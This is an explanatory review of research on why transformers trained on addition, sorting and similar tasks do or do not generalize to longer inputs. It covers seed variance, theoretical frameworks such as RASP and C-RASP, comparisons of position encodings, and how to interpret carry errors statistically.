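Pretraining hundreds of large language models would be very expensive, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues approximated it. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained each whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Each of 80 random replacements counted as a separate run.

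When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or better. The two clusters at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

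Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so many runs in the upper cluster may have learned little beyond the answer format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no failing cluster at the 10% mixture. This may be due to its size, but it could also be due to extra training, since it made five passes through the data and the smaller model made two. The number of runs for the larger model is unclear because the main text gives 80 and an appendix gives 20.

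All the runs of a given model also started from the same pretrained weights in their other layers, so the experiment measures how reliably a model relearns a skill after losing part of its network. Results could vary more or less across separate pretraining runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues hope that others will repeat the test with models pretrained from scratch.

Existing sets of repeated pretraining runs are too small to show clusters clearly. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) tested 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and reports large differences in benchmark accuracy even when only the initial weights varied. *PolyPythias* used ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

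Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, for one skill. The model received a string followed by a second copy without its last token, and succeeded if it ranked the missing token first. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. The main test scored a single example as pass or fail, so it would split the runs into two groups whatever the underlying distribution.

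Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size acquired the skill at very different points in training, and that larger models acquired it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. If addition models behave similarly, some of the failures in the histograms may be runs that would have succeeded with more training.

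## Why runs with the same training loss extrapolate differently

Runs of the same recipe can all reach near-zero training loss and still give different answers to long sums, because many functions agree on every short input and differ on longer ones. Training loss depends only on a model's predictions for the training inputs, so two functions that agree on those inputs have the same loss. The training data therefore do not determine which function the model learns, which is called underdetermination.

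An invented example shows how this can happen in addition. Suppose a model trains on all one million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, in reversed format, with zeros added so that every operand has three digits. It could find the two digits it needs in either of these ways:

- by fixed offset, taking the tokens 7 and 3 places before the latest token;
- by place value, taking the digit of the required place value from each operand.

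In `743+586=`, both rules find 7 and 5, and they find the same digits in every other sum of this size. On four-digit sums they differ. For 2347 + 1685 = 4032, the input is `7432+5861=`:

| Answer digit | Found by fixed offset | Output | Found by place value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 and 8 | 1 | 7 and 5 | 2 |
| Tens | 2 and 6 | 9 | 4 and 8 | 3 |
| Hundreds | `+` and 1 | undefined | 3 and 6 | 0 |
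| Thousands | 5 and `=` | undefined | 2 and 1 | 4 |

Adding four-digit sums to the training data would only move the problem to five digits, since a model could still fit the training data with a separate pair of offsets for each training length. The rule a run learns must therefore depend on something other than the loss, such as the architecture, the initial weights or the order of the data.

Training on a range of lengths narrows the set of solutions that fit the training data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another. Models trained on every length up to a maximum were nearly perfect at twice that length, while models trained on a single length did not extrapolate at all.

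### Two solutions to sorting

The clearest case of two competing solutions inside trained models comes from sorting rather than addition. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to sort whole numbers in ascending order. In most experiments, each training input had 16 different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and no positional encoding. Every run received the same data in the same order, so by design the runs differed only in their initial weights.

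Gatmiry and colleagues compared runs that all sorted 16 numbers perfectly. To find out whether the models sorted in the same way, they used ablation, which means disabling part of a trained model and measuring what it can still do. No model could sort without the first attention layer. Without the second, some models still sorted every sequence correctly and others sorted almost none, with hardly any in between. They call the first kind single-stage solutions and the second kind two-stage solutions. Only the two-stage models extrapolated almost perfectly, up to inputs containing every number from 1 to N.

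The difference comes largely from numbers that lie close together. After writing one number, the model has to find the next larger one in the input, and the gap is the difference between the two. If K numbers come from the range 1 to N, then:

mean gap = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

With N = 256, the mean gap is about 15 for 16 numbers, 2 for 128 numbers and exactly 1 for 256. A model can therefore do very well on 16 numbers even if it doesn't handle crowded inputs reliably, but it has to handle them reliably to do well on 200 numbers.

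Gatmiry and colleagues tested this with inputs of only consecutive numbers in scrambled order. For models trained on 32 numbers, such inputs are expected to make up about 10⁻³⁹ of the training data. Two-stage models still got every position right, while single-stage models got 89% right, which would leave very few sequences free of errors. When the training inputs had 64 numbers and small gaps were common, single-stage models also handled consecutive numbers perfectly.

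In a two-stage model, the attention layers partly specialize by the size of the gap between the current number and the next. With the second layer disabled, most two-stage models could still find the next number when it was exactly one larger. When the researchers forced the second layer to attend to a number of their choice, the model nearly always wrote that number, whatever the gap. Forcing the first layer's attention had less effect through the path that bypasses the second layer as the gap grew.

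The first layer may also give the second a rough upper limit for the next number, leaving it fewer candidates to search. The evidence for this is less direct, but two-stage models do concentrate their attention more. On inputs eight times the training length, about three tokens on average each received more than 4% of the first layer's attention in two-stage models, compared with nearly nine in single-stage models.

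Models do not always need to use two layers to extrapolate. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage models also extrapolated. When they trained on fewer than 16 numbers, two-stage models varied in how far they extrapolated. The split into a group that extrapolates and a group that doesn't therefore occurs only in a narrow range of settings.

### Steering a run towards one solution

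Within those settings, the scale of the initial weights can decide the outcome. The program draws the weights at random with a chosen standard deviation, and Gatmiry and colleagues changed this value in one layer at a time. They trained 100 seeds in each condition, on 16 numbers from 1 to 128:

| Initial scale, layer 1 | Initial scale, layer 2 | Two-stage runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
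| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

One proposed explanation is that a layer with larger initial weights receives larger gradients at first and so develops sooner. If the first layer solves the task early, little training signal is left to make the second layer useful.

This is stronger evidence for the role of initialization than a comparison between seeds. Two runs with different initial weights may also differ because of rounding on the graphics processor, but rounding can't plausibly move a hundred runs from 26% to 100%. However, some of the models that started with a larger second layer relied on it too heavily and extrapolated less well than other two-stage models.

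Task difficulty and model size also affect whether a run is single-stage or two-stage. Nearly all runs were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, widening the token vectors from 32 to 80 entries reduced the share of two-stage runs from 100% to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that models learn to use the second layer when one layer cannot easily distinguish neighbouring numbers.

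The pattern reverses when the task is to find only the smallest number. Some runs again used one attention layer and others two, but the runs that used one extrapolated better. Those that used two failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer inputs.

Single-stage models had more trouble with duplicates, which this task allowed. A possible reason follows from the softmax. Suppose the minimum has attention score a₁ and there are n copies of the next smallest number, each with score a₂. The minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if:

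e^(a₁) > n e^(a₂), or equivalently a₁ − a₂ > log n

The required margin grows with the number of copies, and a second layer may help provide it. In both tasks, each solution has its own weak inputs, and how well it extrapolates depends on whether those inputs become more common with length. In a third task, paying a sum by always taking the largest coin that fits, models that relied more on the second layer tended to extrapolate better, but the models formed a continuous range instead of two groups.

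These results are about sorting, and the mechanism has no direct counterpart in addition. A sorting model finds a token by its value and doesn't need its position, whereas an adding model has to match digits by place value. Addition does have long carry chains, which are rare but become more common with length. But with random digits, their number grows only about in proportion to the number of columns, so a 100-digit sum has roughly 2.5 times as many as a 40-digit sum.

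Earlier work found evidence that networks can learn different mechanisms for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks represented numbers as points on a circle. In the "Clock" solution, a network in effect adds the angles of the two points, and in the "Pizza" solution it uses the point halfway between them. According to Gatmiry and colleagues, changes to the architecture could determine which solution emerged. They also cite *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), which argues that some of these apparently different mechanisms may be versions of the same algorithm. Modular addition has a finite table of problems and doesn't involve extrapolating to longer inputs, so both solutions can be correct on every problem.

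### Which tasks have a solution that works at every length

For sorting, some runs learn a solution that extrapolates. For other tasks, a transformer may be unable to learn one, and then changing the seed can't help.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a way to tell which tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute, and RASP-L is a restricted version meant to contain only programs that a transformer can learn. RASP-L programs have no loops. They may compare two positions or move from one position to the next, but may not do arithmetic on positions, such as halving one to find the middle of the input.

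Under the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer that has mastered its training lengths is likely to extrapolate if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be diverse enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. The diversity requirement is meant to rule out underdetermination, though the conjecture gives no practical way to check it.

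For addition without hints, the conjecture predicts that models will fail to generalize to longer inputs, because matching corresponding digits seems to require arithmetic on positions. In the experiments, models did no better than chance on inputs at least five tokens longer than those in training. With index hints, a program can find each digit by its marker. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote such programs for both digit orders, and the one for reversed digits is much shorter.

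They then trained 20 runs at each of several training lengths and tested them on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains. In reversed format with hints, most runs extrapolated perfectly once the training sums went beyond 40 digits. In standard format with hints, none extrapolated to these sums unless the training data included equal shares of carry chains of every length, as the diversity requirement would suggest.

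A weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore develops a version that allows proofs. It uses C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a program can check whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both. Programs can also use positions in limited ways, such as looking a fixed number of tokens back.

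Their main theorem is about an idealized learner:

1. For each length n, the learner considers every transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2.
2. It picks one that is close to the simplest. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the size and precision of the weights, and attention between distant positions.
3. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n.

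Actual training uses only a sample of the short inputs and does not search for the simplest transformer, so the theorem gives no success rate across seeds. It also covers only models with learned absolute positional encodings or no positional encoding.

Huang and colleagues also prove that addition of n-digit numbers is not in the class of tasks with this guarantee. For any task in the class, the information from the first half of a string that is needed to process the second half fits into a message whose length grows only logarithmically with the string's length. In a written-out sum, the first half contains the whole first operand. The message must identify that operand, because subtracting the second operand from the answer recovers it. An n-digit number takes about 3.3n bits, so for large n the message is too short.

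The theory allows plain addition to extrapolate up to some multiple of the training length, but predicts failure once test inputs are long enough.

Huang and colleagues show that their guarantee covers induction heads, which can match index hints, but only when the set of markers is fixed. The 100-digit experiment used 102 markers, so no number could have more than 102 digits unless markers repeated.

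In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) allow an unlimited supply of markers. They use an extension of C-RASP that can test whether two markers match without having learned each one separately. They prove that, under an idealized learner, a transformer that writes out its steps can learn to simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, at all sufficiently large lengths. Each memory cell must have a unique marker, and the steps must be in a suitable format. They regard the result as a theoretical justification for index hints. It supports the prediction that hinted addition can extrapolate, but does not prove this for the addition formats used in these experiments.

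Carries are a separate problem because the carry into a column depends on the nearest lower column whose digits don't add to 9. A column that does add to 9 passes on whatever carry it receives. Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP can't express the general form of this task, in which the answer depends on the last non-neutral symbol. Reversed format avoids the problem because the model can infer the carry from the previous column alone.

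Tracking a carry is an example of a regular language, a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check one symbol at a time. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give a procedure that decides for any regular language whether C-RASP can express it. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 characters extrapolated very differently on two similar languages from the paper, one with strings made of the blocks `ab` and `bbaa` and the other with strings made of `ab` and `aabb`. The procedure doesn't apply to the addition of two numbers written one after the other, because a fixed number of states can't store a first operand of arbitrary length.

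### When every run fails and when only some do

A program that works at every length may still be very hard to learn from short inputs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study how long the training inputs must be. Any two programs that compute different functions have a shortest input on which they differ, such as the four-digit sum in the invented example above. The length complexity f(c) is the maximum length of this shortest input over all such pairs of programs of size at most c. A learner that knows the correct outputs for all inputs up to length f(c) can rule out every wrong function in that class.

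Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute an upper bound on f(c) for C-RASP programs, even those corresponding to two-layer transformers. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, which is closer to how real models run, a bound exists but grows exponentially with program size in the worst case.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, use a related bound to explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. C-RASP can't express the parity of the number of a's in a string in general, but it can if the string has at most k a's. Transformers still failed to extrapolate on this restricted task at k = 50. The paper's upper bound on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with k, though it doesn't prove that so many are necessary. For checking whether a string has more than k a's, the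 upper bound grows only polynomially, and transformers extrapolated much better.

Every run might fail because no general solution exists for that kind of transformer, or because one exists but needs far more data than the runs had. Experiments alone can't easily distinguish either case from a low success rate. Five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%, and twenty out of twenty with a rate of up to about 14%. A single run that extrapolates far beyond its training length shows that the architecture can represent a solution at least up to the tested length.

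Changing the format or the training data can change how many runs extrapolate. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found no extrapolation on parity when models had to give the answer directly. They added index hints and had the model write down the running parity after each 1, so that each prediction required only one step. With training strings of up to 30 bits, some of the 20 runs extrapolated perfectly to 50 bits, and with strings of up to 40 bits, all of them did. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the architecture instead. It gives solutions to addition, parity and copying that repeat a RASP-L program as many times as the input requires, and reports that looped transformers extrapolate better than the baseline methods.

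Theories that predict which tasks extrapolate don't explain why seeds differ when the model can learn a solution that extrapolates. RASP-L has a one-line program for sorting, yet only 26% of the sorting runs with equal initial scales found the two-stage solution. One likely reason is that RASP-L treats comparisons between numbers as exact, while a trained attention layer only has to separate neighbouring numbers well enough for its training inputs. That requirement is much weaker for 16 numbers than for 200.

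## How position encodings, digit reversal and index hints affect one another

The recipe that reached 100 digits combined reversed format, index hints, FIRE and randomized position encoding. Zhou and colleagues found that some methods that help with one position encoding hurt with another, so researchers can't test the methods one at a time and add up the gains.

### Measuring an interaction

Two methods interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. There are four conditions to compare:

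I = (both − second alone) − (first alone − neither)

Zhou and colleagues present their comparisons as curves without printed values, so this example uses invented accuracies on long sums:

| | Standard format | Reversed format |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 2% | 6% |
| With hints | 30% | 90% |

Hints add 84 points in reversed format and 28 in standard format, so I = 84 − 28 = 56 points. Reversal adds 60 points with hints and 4 without, which also gives I = 60 − 4 = 56 points.

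The value of I depends on how much room the scores have to move. Suppose a model gets 10% of digits wrong with neither method, and each method divides that error rate by ten whether or not the other is present. In terms of error rates, the methods don't interact at all. If digit errors are independent, exact match still shows an interaction, and its sign changes with length:

| Operand length | Neither | Either one alone | Both | I (points) |
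|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 31% | 90% | 99% | −49 |
| 40 digits | 1% | 66% | 96% | −35 |
| 100 digits | 0% | 36% | 90% | +18 |

At 10 digits, either method alone nearly reaches the ceiling, so adding the other helps little. At 100 digits, the floor at zero hides part of what one method does alone, so the gain from using both looks larger than the sum of the separate gains. A ceiling or floor can also hide a real interaction, because if all four conditions score 100% at 20 digits and 0% at 200, I is zero at both lengths.

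A ceiling on accuracy can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss, so if a method raises accuracy with one position encoding and lowers it with another, the scale of measurement isn't the cause.

### Changing one part of the recipe at a time

An ablation of a training recipe removes or replaces one part and trains new models. Zhou and colleagues did this with four position encodings. They used reversed format, index hints and sums of up to 40 digits, except when testing one of these. They also tried random spaces, an earlier method that inserts blanks between digits at random, and used a special token for the blank.

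| Change | RoPE | KerpleLog | NoPE | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove index hints | Moderate at trained lengths, fails beyond | Moderate at trained lengths, fails beyond | Poor even at 40 digits | Poor even at 40 digits |
| Standard instead of reversed format | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse, but as good as RoPE in reversed format |
| Add random spaces | Slightly better | Slightly better | Much worse | Much worse |
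| Randomize positions | – | Much worse | – | Much better |
| 268 million parameters instead of 25 million | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |

The dashes mark combinations for which the paper's text states no result. NoPE has no position numbers to randomize.

Each of the last three rows shows a gain for one encoding and a loss for another, while hints and reversal help every encoding, though by different amounts. Without hints, NoPE and FIRE fail in-distribution at 40 digits under every seed, but they do reasonably well in-distribution when trained on at most 10 digits. The larger model did better with all four encodings when training stopped at 10 or 20 digits, and the table's mixed results for model size appear only with longer training sums.

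These ablations can't show how hints and reversal interact. The runs without hints use reversed format and the runs in standard format use hints, so no run omits both. This is always the case when ablations remove only one part at a time from the full recipe.

The comparison between encodings is also partly confounded. Random spaces and randomized positions help only some encodings, so Zhou and colleagues chose the settings that suited each one. FIRE's advantage over NoPE was therefore measured with randomized positions for FIRE but not for NoPE.

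### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Zhou and colleagues mostly present their reasons for each method as beliefs. Their explanation for index hints is that a model can find a digit by matching its marker, as an induction head does. An independent reimplementation in *Position Coupling* (2024) offers some support. Hints again improved length generalization, though the models failed completely from 70 digits on. One-layer models with hints could not even learn their training sums, which the explanation predicts because an induction head needs two attention layers. This isn't a decisive test, since one-layer models are weaker in other ways too.

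Nobody seems to have tested why NoPE and FIRE fail at trained lengths without hints. For NoPE, a proof by Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, suggests one possibility. They show how a first layer can work out a token's position t:

1. One attention head gives equal weight to all t tokens so far.
2. It reads the value 1 from the start token and 0 from every other token.
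3. The average is 1/t, from which later parts of the network can recover t.

Neighbouring positions then differ by 1/t − 1/(t + 1) = 1/(t(t + 1)). The difference is about 0.0011 at position 30, near the end of a 10-digit sum, and 0.00007 at position 120, near the end of a 40-digit sum. If trained NoPE models use a signal of this kind, they must distinguish values about 16 times closer together in the longer sum. With index hints, they don't need to count so exactly.

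FIRE probably does poorly without index hints because its positions are randomized. Randomizing them obscures how many tokens separate two digits, and a model without hints needs that count to match digits. This explanation assumes that the FIRE runs without hints kept the randomized positions of the full recipe. Training FIRE without hints and with ordinary positions would test it.

The case for reversal rests partly on how addition works, since each answer digit then depends only on its own column and the one before, but models may not use this. Zhou and colleagues found that models improve suddenly when trained in reversed format and gradually in standard format, and they interpret the jump as the moment when the model learns the correct algorithm. The curves alone don't establish this. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models trained to add four numbers below 1,000 with reversed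 output learned the tens, hundreds and thousands while the error in the units digit stayed high, both with RoPE and with a relative bias. So a model can improve in reversed format without working from the units upwards, at least on short sums of four numbers.

A number format may help mainly through its effect on the output. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) separately varied whether three-digit numbers appeared as one token or three in the input and in the output. Output tokenization accounted for most of the effect on reversed addition. The experiment didn't change digit order or test longer sums, but applying the same design to digit order would show whether reversing only the answer is enough.

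Random spaces were meant to stop models from relying on fixed positions. The following explanations of their effects are conjecture. With RoPE and KerpleLog, random spaces expose the model to more varied distances during training, which may lead it to rely more on the index hints. With NoPE, the model can infer position only from the count of earlier tokens, and the spaces make that count unreliable. With FIRE, randomized positions already vary the distances, so random spaces may add only noise.

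The rationale for randomized positions is better developed. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) identifies an obstacle to length generalization, which is that particular tokens have different position numbers in long test inputs than in training. Random numbering can reduce this mismatch. It is less clear why it helps FIRE and harms KerpleLog. KerpleLog's bias, unlike FIRE's, can only fall with distance, so random gaps may lower the scores of the right tokens unpredictably. Randomization also helps encodings other than FIRE. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026), drawing fractional position numbers at random improved copying considerably and beat NoPE. The method works with sinusoidal and rotary encodings.

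### The dispute over NoPE and FIRE

Kazemnejad and colleagues concluded that transformers extrapolate best with no positional encoding at all. Zhou and colleagues say that their results with FIRE counter this finding. The two studies overlap very little:

| | Kazemnejad and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten, including addition | Addition |
| Encodings | Sinusoidal, T5 bias, ALiBi, RoPE, NoPE | RoPE, KerpleLog, NoPE, FIRE |
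| Addition format | Standard, no hints | Reversed, with hints |
| Usual training length | Up to 20 | Up to 40 |
| Longest test | 40 | 100 |
| Training examples | 100,000 per task | 30 million |
| Model | 107 million parameters | 25 million parameters |
| Runs | 3 per task and encoding | 10 per encoding |
| Main summary | Mean rank across tasks | Best run |

The ALiBi bias decreases linearly with distance. The T5 bias comes from a table of learned values, in which all distances beyond a limit share one entry. Both studies trained their models from scratch.

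Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five encodings, and NoPE came first, with the T5 bias close behind. They didn't test FIRE, so they could not have found NoPE better than it. Zhou and colleagues tested only two of the same encodings, RoPE and NoPE, and the two studies don't seem to disagree about them. In Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments, RoPE did so poorly at 90 digits that they plotted its progress at 70 digits instead.

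A mean rank also measures something different from a best run. An encoding can have the best mean rank over ten tasks without being the best at addition, and its rank on a task is the same whether it leads by one point or fifty.

Training length complicates the dispute further. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) lists earlier results for addition, including an extension from 30 digits to 45 with NoPE and index hints. The full FIRE recipe got no further from the same training length. It outperformed NoPE only with 40-digit training, where the best NoPE run visibly declined after 60 digits. FIRE's advantage may therefore depend on long training sums as well as hints, though the 45-digit results come from different experiments. The 2024 paper also lists an extension from 10 digits to 11 with NoPE, reversed format and random spaces. Random spaces hurt NoPE in the later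 ablation, which used hints and longer sums, so their effect may also depend on hints or sum length.

The training procedure can also change how NoPE ranks against other encodings. Huang and colleagues found absolute encoding better than NoPE, the opposite of the 2023 result. They attribute the difference to training coverage, since their training included every position used in testing, while the earlier study's training left out the higher positions. Comparisons of encodings therefore depend partly on how well training covers each encoding's range of positions.

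Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that the best format for a model's written calculation steps depended on the position encoding. They varied which of five components, such as the remaining digits or the updated carry, each step included. Writing out the steps improved extrapolation only on addition, whatever the encoding.

In pretrained models, the differences between encodings can disappear on short problems. The same researchers pretrained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on computer code, with inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. On longer code, the RoPE model's predictions broke down by 1,400 tokens, while the NoPE and ALiBi models deteriorated only beyond that length. But after fine-tuning on the algorithmic tasks, all three performed identically, because even the longest problems were well within the pretraining length.

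### What newer comparisons add

Longer inputs usually contain positions that never occurred in training and also put related tokens at new distances from each other. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) changes only the distances. Its models always receive 256 tokens and have to copy ten of them after a delay, which was 15 to 25 tokens in training and ranged up to 120 in testing.

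All three encodings did well at the trained delays. At other delays, NoPE did best and RoPE did worst. RoPE's poor result can't be due to unfamiliar positions, since the input never got longer. Longer sums without index hints also put matching digits at distances not seen in training.

This result favors NoPE over RoPE and ALiBi, but the study didn't test FIRE. The result also depends on model size. In small models, NoPE struggled even at trained delays, while RoPE and ALiBi were more stable. The study's widest models had the same width as the 25-million-parameter addition model, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that NoPE gets worse at 268 million parameters.

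Nevermann and Gros also trained models on two copying tasks together, one of which required copying only even numbers. Adding this second task mostly hurt RoPE models at delays not seen in training. It mostly helped NoPE and ALiBi models at moderate distances but hurt them at larger ones. In the addition experiments described earlier, RoPE models often benefited from longer related tasks, so the effect of adding a second task depends on more than the encoding.

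RoPE can also extrapolate perfectly. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), small models had to output the token three places back at every position. After training on sequences of up to 16 tokens, models with RoPE still had 100% accuracy at 48 tokens, while accuracy with learned absolute encoding fell to 37%. How RoPE ranks against other encodings may depend largely on whether the distance to the required token is fixed, as it is in this task but not in addition without index hints.

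*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) found a similar switch in ranking between RoPE and NoPE on formal languages, sets of strings defined by exact rules. It tested seven values of the base, the number that determines RoPE's rotation speeds. RoPE extrapolated further than NoPE at six of the seven values on a language that depends on the immediately preceding symbol, but did worse at all seven on two languages that depend on whether something occurred at any earlier point.

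*Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) compares FIRE directly with other position encodings on a set of algorithmic tasks. ALiBi was the most accurate in most settings, with FIRE close behind. NoPE was competitive on one task but less accurate than both overall, and RoPE did poorly. This agrees with the addition result that FIRE can outperform NoPE, but it is not evidence that FIRE is the best encoding in general.

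In the broadest recent test, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained models with nine encodings at three sizes, using five seeds each. They trained on inputs up to size 32 and tested on inputs up to size 256. No encoding succeeded on every task. Sinusoidal encoding extrapolated when a model had to return the item at a given place in a list, and relative encodings extrapolated on the lookup that an induction head performs. Only NoPE succeeded at tracking nested brackets of unlimited depth. None of the 135 runs on binary addition extrapolated to size 256.

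### Separating an interaction from luck with seeds

An interaction is harder to measure than the effect of one method, because four averages contribute error instead of two. Let σ be the standard deviation of accuracy across runs and n the number of runs per condition. If σ is the same in all four conditions:

standard error of I = 2σ / √n

Suppose σ is 30 points, which is plausible when some runs nearly fail and others nearly succeed. The 95% margin of error for I is then about ±57 points with five runs per condition and ±38 with ten, the numbers of runs Zhou and colleagues used. Detecting a 20-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 71 runs per condition, or 284 in all.

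They also plot the best run for most of their comparisons, which can show an interaction where none exists. If each run had a 10% chance of success in all four conditions, neither method would have any effect, but the best of ten runs would still succeed in about 65% of conditions. If success means 90% accuracy and failure 0%, the best runs would show an interaction of at least 90 points in about 60% of such experiments. Best runs can also hide a real effect. A method that raises the success rate from 30% to 90% would hardly change the plot, since ten runs at 30% include at least one success 97% of the time.

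The newer studies have the same problem. Nevermann and Gros show the best of five runs, arguing that runs that never learned to copy provide no evidence about new distances. They plot the other runs in an appendix and describe the differences as minor. Altabaa and colleagues count an encoding as successful on a task if one seed at one model size succeeds. NoPE's success on nested brackets is based on one of five runs at one size. If each of the 135 runs had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 74% chance of at least one success, and luck would determine which encoding got the credit. There is a theoretical reason to expect NoPE to succeed on this task, though, because a transformer without positional encoding can solve it by counting brackets.

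*Indexing* (2026) avoids this difficulty by counting successful runs. It compared five encodings across several architectures, with three seeds each, on finding an item by its place in a list. Only an encoding based on each position and its square had perfect accuracy in every run at length 32, and at length 64 it fell short in only one run. The paper tested only trained lengths, but the same kind of count would make the addition ablations much easier to interpret.

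Luck can't easily explain the failures without hints. With FIRE, every run with hints was perfect at the training lengths, and every run without them did poorly at 40 digits. If hints made no difference, the chance of such a clean split would be only 1 in 252, even with just five runs of each kind. Random spaces hurt NoPE and FIRE, and randomized positions hurt KerpleLog. These losses are not ceiling effects, but measuring their size would take success rates from many more runs.

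## What the errors say about whether a model carries correctly

A model that solves 98% of 100-digit sums may have learned to carry but still make occasional mistakes, or it may have learned a shortcut that fails only on rare inputs. Exact match alone can't distinguish the two. How accuracy changes with length, where the wrong digits are, and which sums go wrong can help.

### What a constant error rate predicts

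Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer wrong with the same probability e, and that errors in different digits are independent. For an answer of n digits:

exact match = (1 − e)ⁿ

A 100-digit sum has 101 output digits, including one for a final carry. If a model solves 98% of such sums, its per-digit error rate is e = 1 − 0.98^(1/101), or about 0.0002, which is one wrong digit in 5,000. The same error rate gives 99.2% accuracy at 40 digits and about 82% at 1,000 digits. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even if the model's procedure works equally well at every length.

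A procedure that fits only certain lengths should show a rising error rate. Solving the formula for e gives the rate implied by the accuracy at each length, as in these two invented runs:

| Operand length | Run A, exact match | Implied e | Run B, exact match | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 digits | 99.2% | 0.0002 | 99.9% | 0.00002 |
| 70 digits | 98.6% | 0.0002 | 98.0% | 0.0003 |
| 100 digits | 98.0% | 0.0002 | 60.0% | 0.005 |

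Run B is more accurate at 40 digits, but its error rate rises about 200-fold by 100 digits. Errors that cluster at particular positions, such as beyond the 40th digit, would also suggest a rule tied to the training lengths.

The prediction for 1,000 digits depends heavily on errors at different digits being independent. If a model garbles the whole answer on 2% of sums, whatever their length, it will score 98% at both 100 and 1,000 digits. One error can also cause another. In reversed format, a model may infer the carry from the digit it has just written, so if that digit is wrong, the next one may be wrong too.

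### Random sums contain almost no long carries

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add to 10 or more and generate a carry. Another 10 add to exactly 9 and pass on any carry they receive. With uniformly random digits, the expected number of carries in an N-digit sum that pass through at least k further columns is:

0.45 × 0.1ᵏ × (N − k)

A test set of 1,000 random 100-digit sums should therefore contain about this many:

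| Further columns the carry passes through | Expected number in 1,000 sums |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4,455 |
| 2 or more | 441 |
| 3 or more | 44 |
| 4 or more | 4.3 |
| 5 or more | 0.4 |

About two in three such test sets contain no carry that passes through five further columns. Long carries are also rare in training sets. Thirty million random sums of 1 to 40 digits would include roughly 2,100 carries that pass through five further columns, but probably none that pass through nine.

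This makes a shortcut possible. A model could write answers in standard format and check only the next four columns to the right to decide whether a carry will arrive, assuming that none will if all four add to 9. It would get a sum wrong whenever a carry passes through four or more columns, but it would still solve about 99.6% of random 100-digit sums, more than the best model in the 2024 experiment. A model that checked only three columns would solve 95.7%.

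The accuracy of this shortcut would also follow (1 − e)ⁿ closely, because a long chain is about equally likely to end at any column. So a constant error rate on random sums is evidence against a rule tied to length, but not against a limit on how far the model can carry. Only sums built to contain long chains can test for that limit.

### The errors of the 100-digit models

Zhou and colleagues divided their models' errors into those with and without a carry and found no significant difference. They concluded that carrying is not a major obstacle to length generalization, so they used random sums instead of a sample balanced by carries.

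The paper doesn't define the two categories, but it presumably classifies digits rather than whole sums, because practically every random 100-digit sum contains a carry. About half the columns in a random sum receive a carry, so equal numbers of errors would mean equal error rates. However, nine in ten of these carries start in the adjacent column, so the comparison is good evidence that the models handle short carries but hardly tests long ones.

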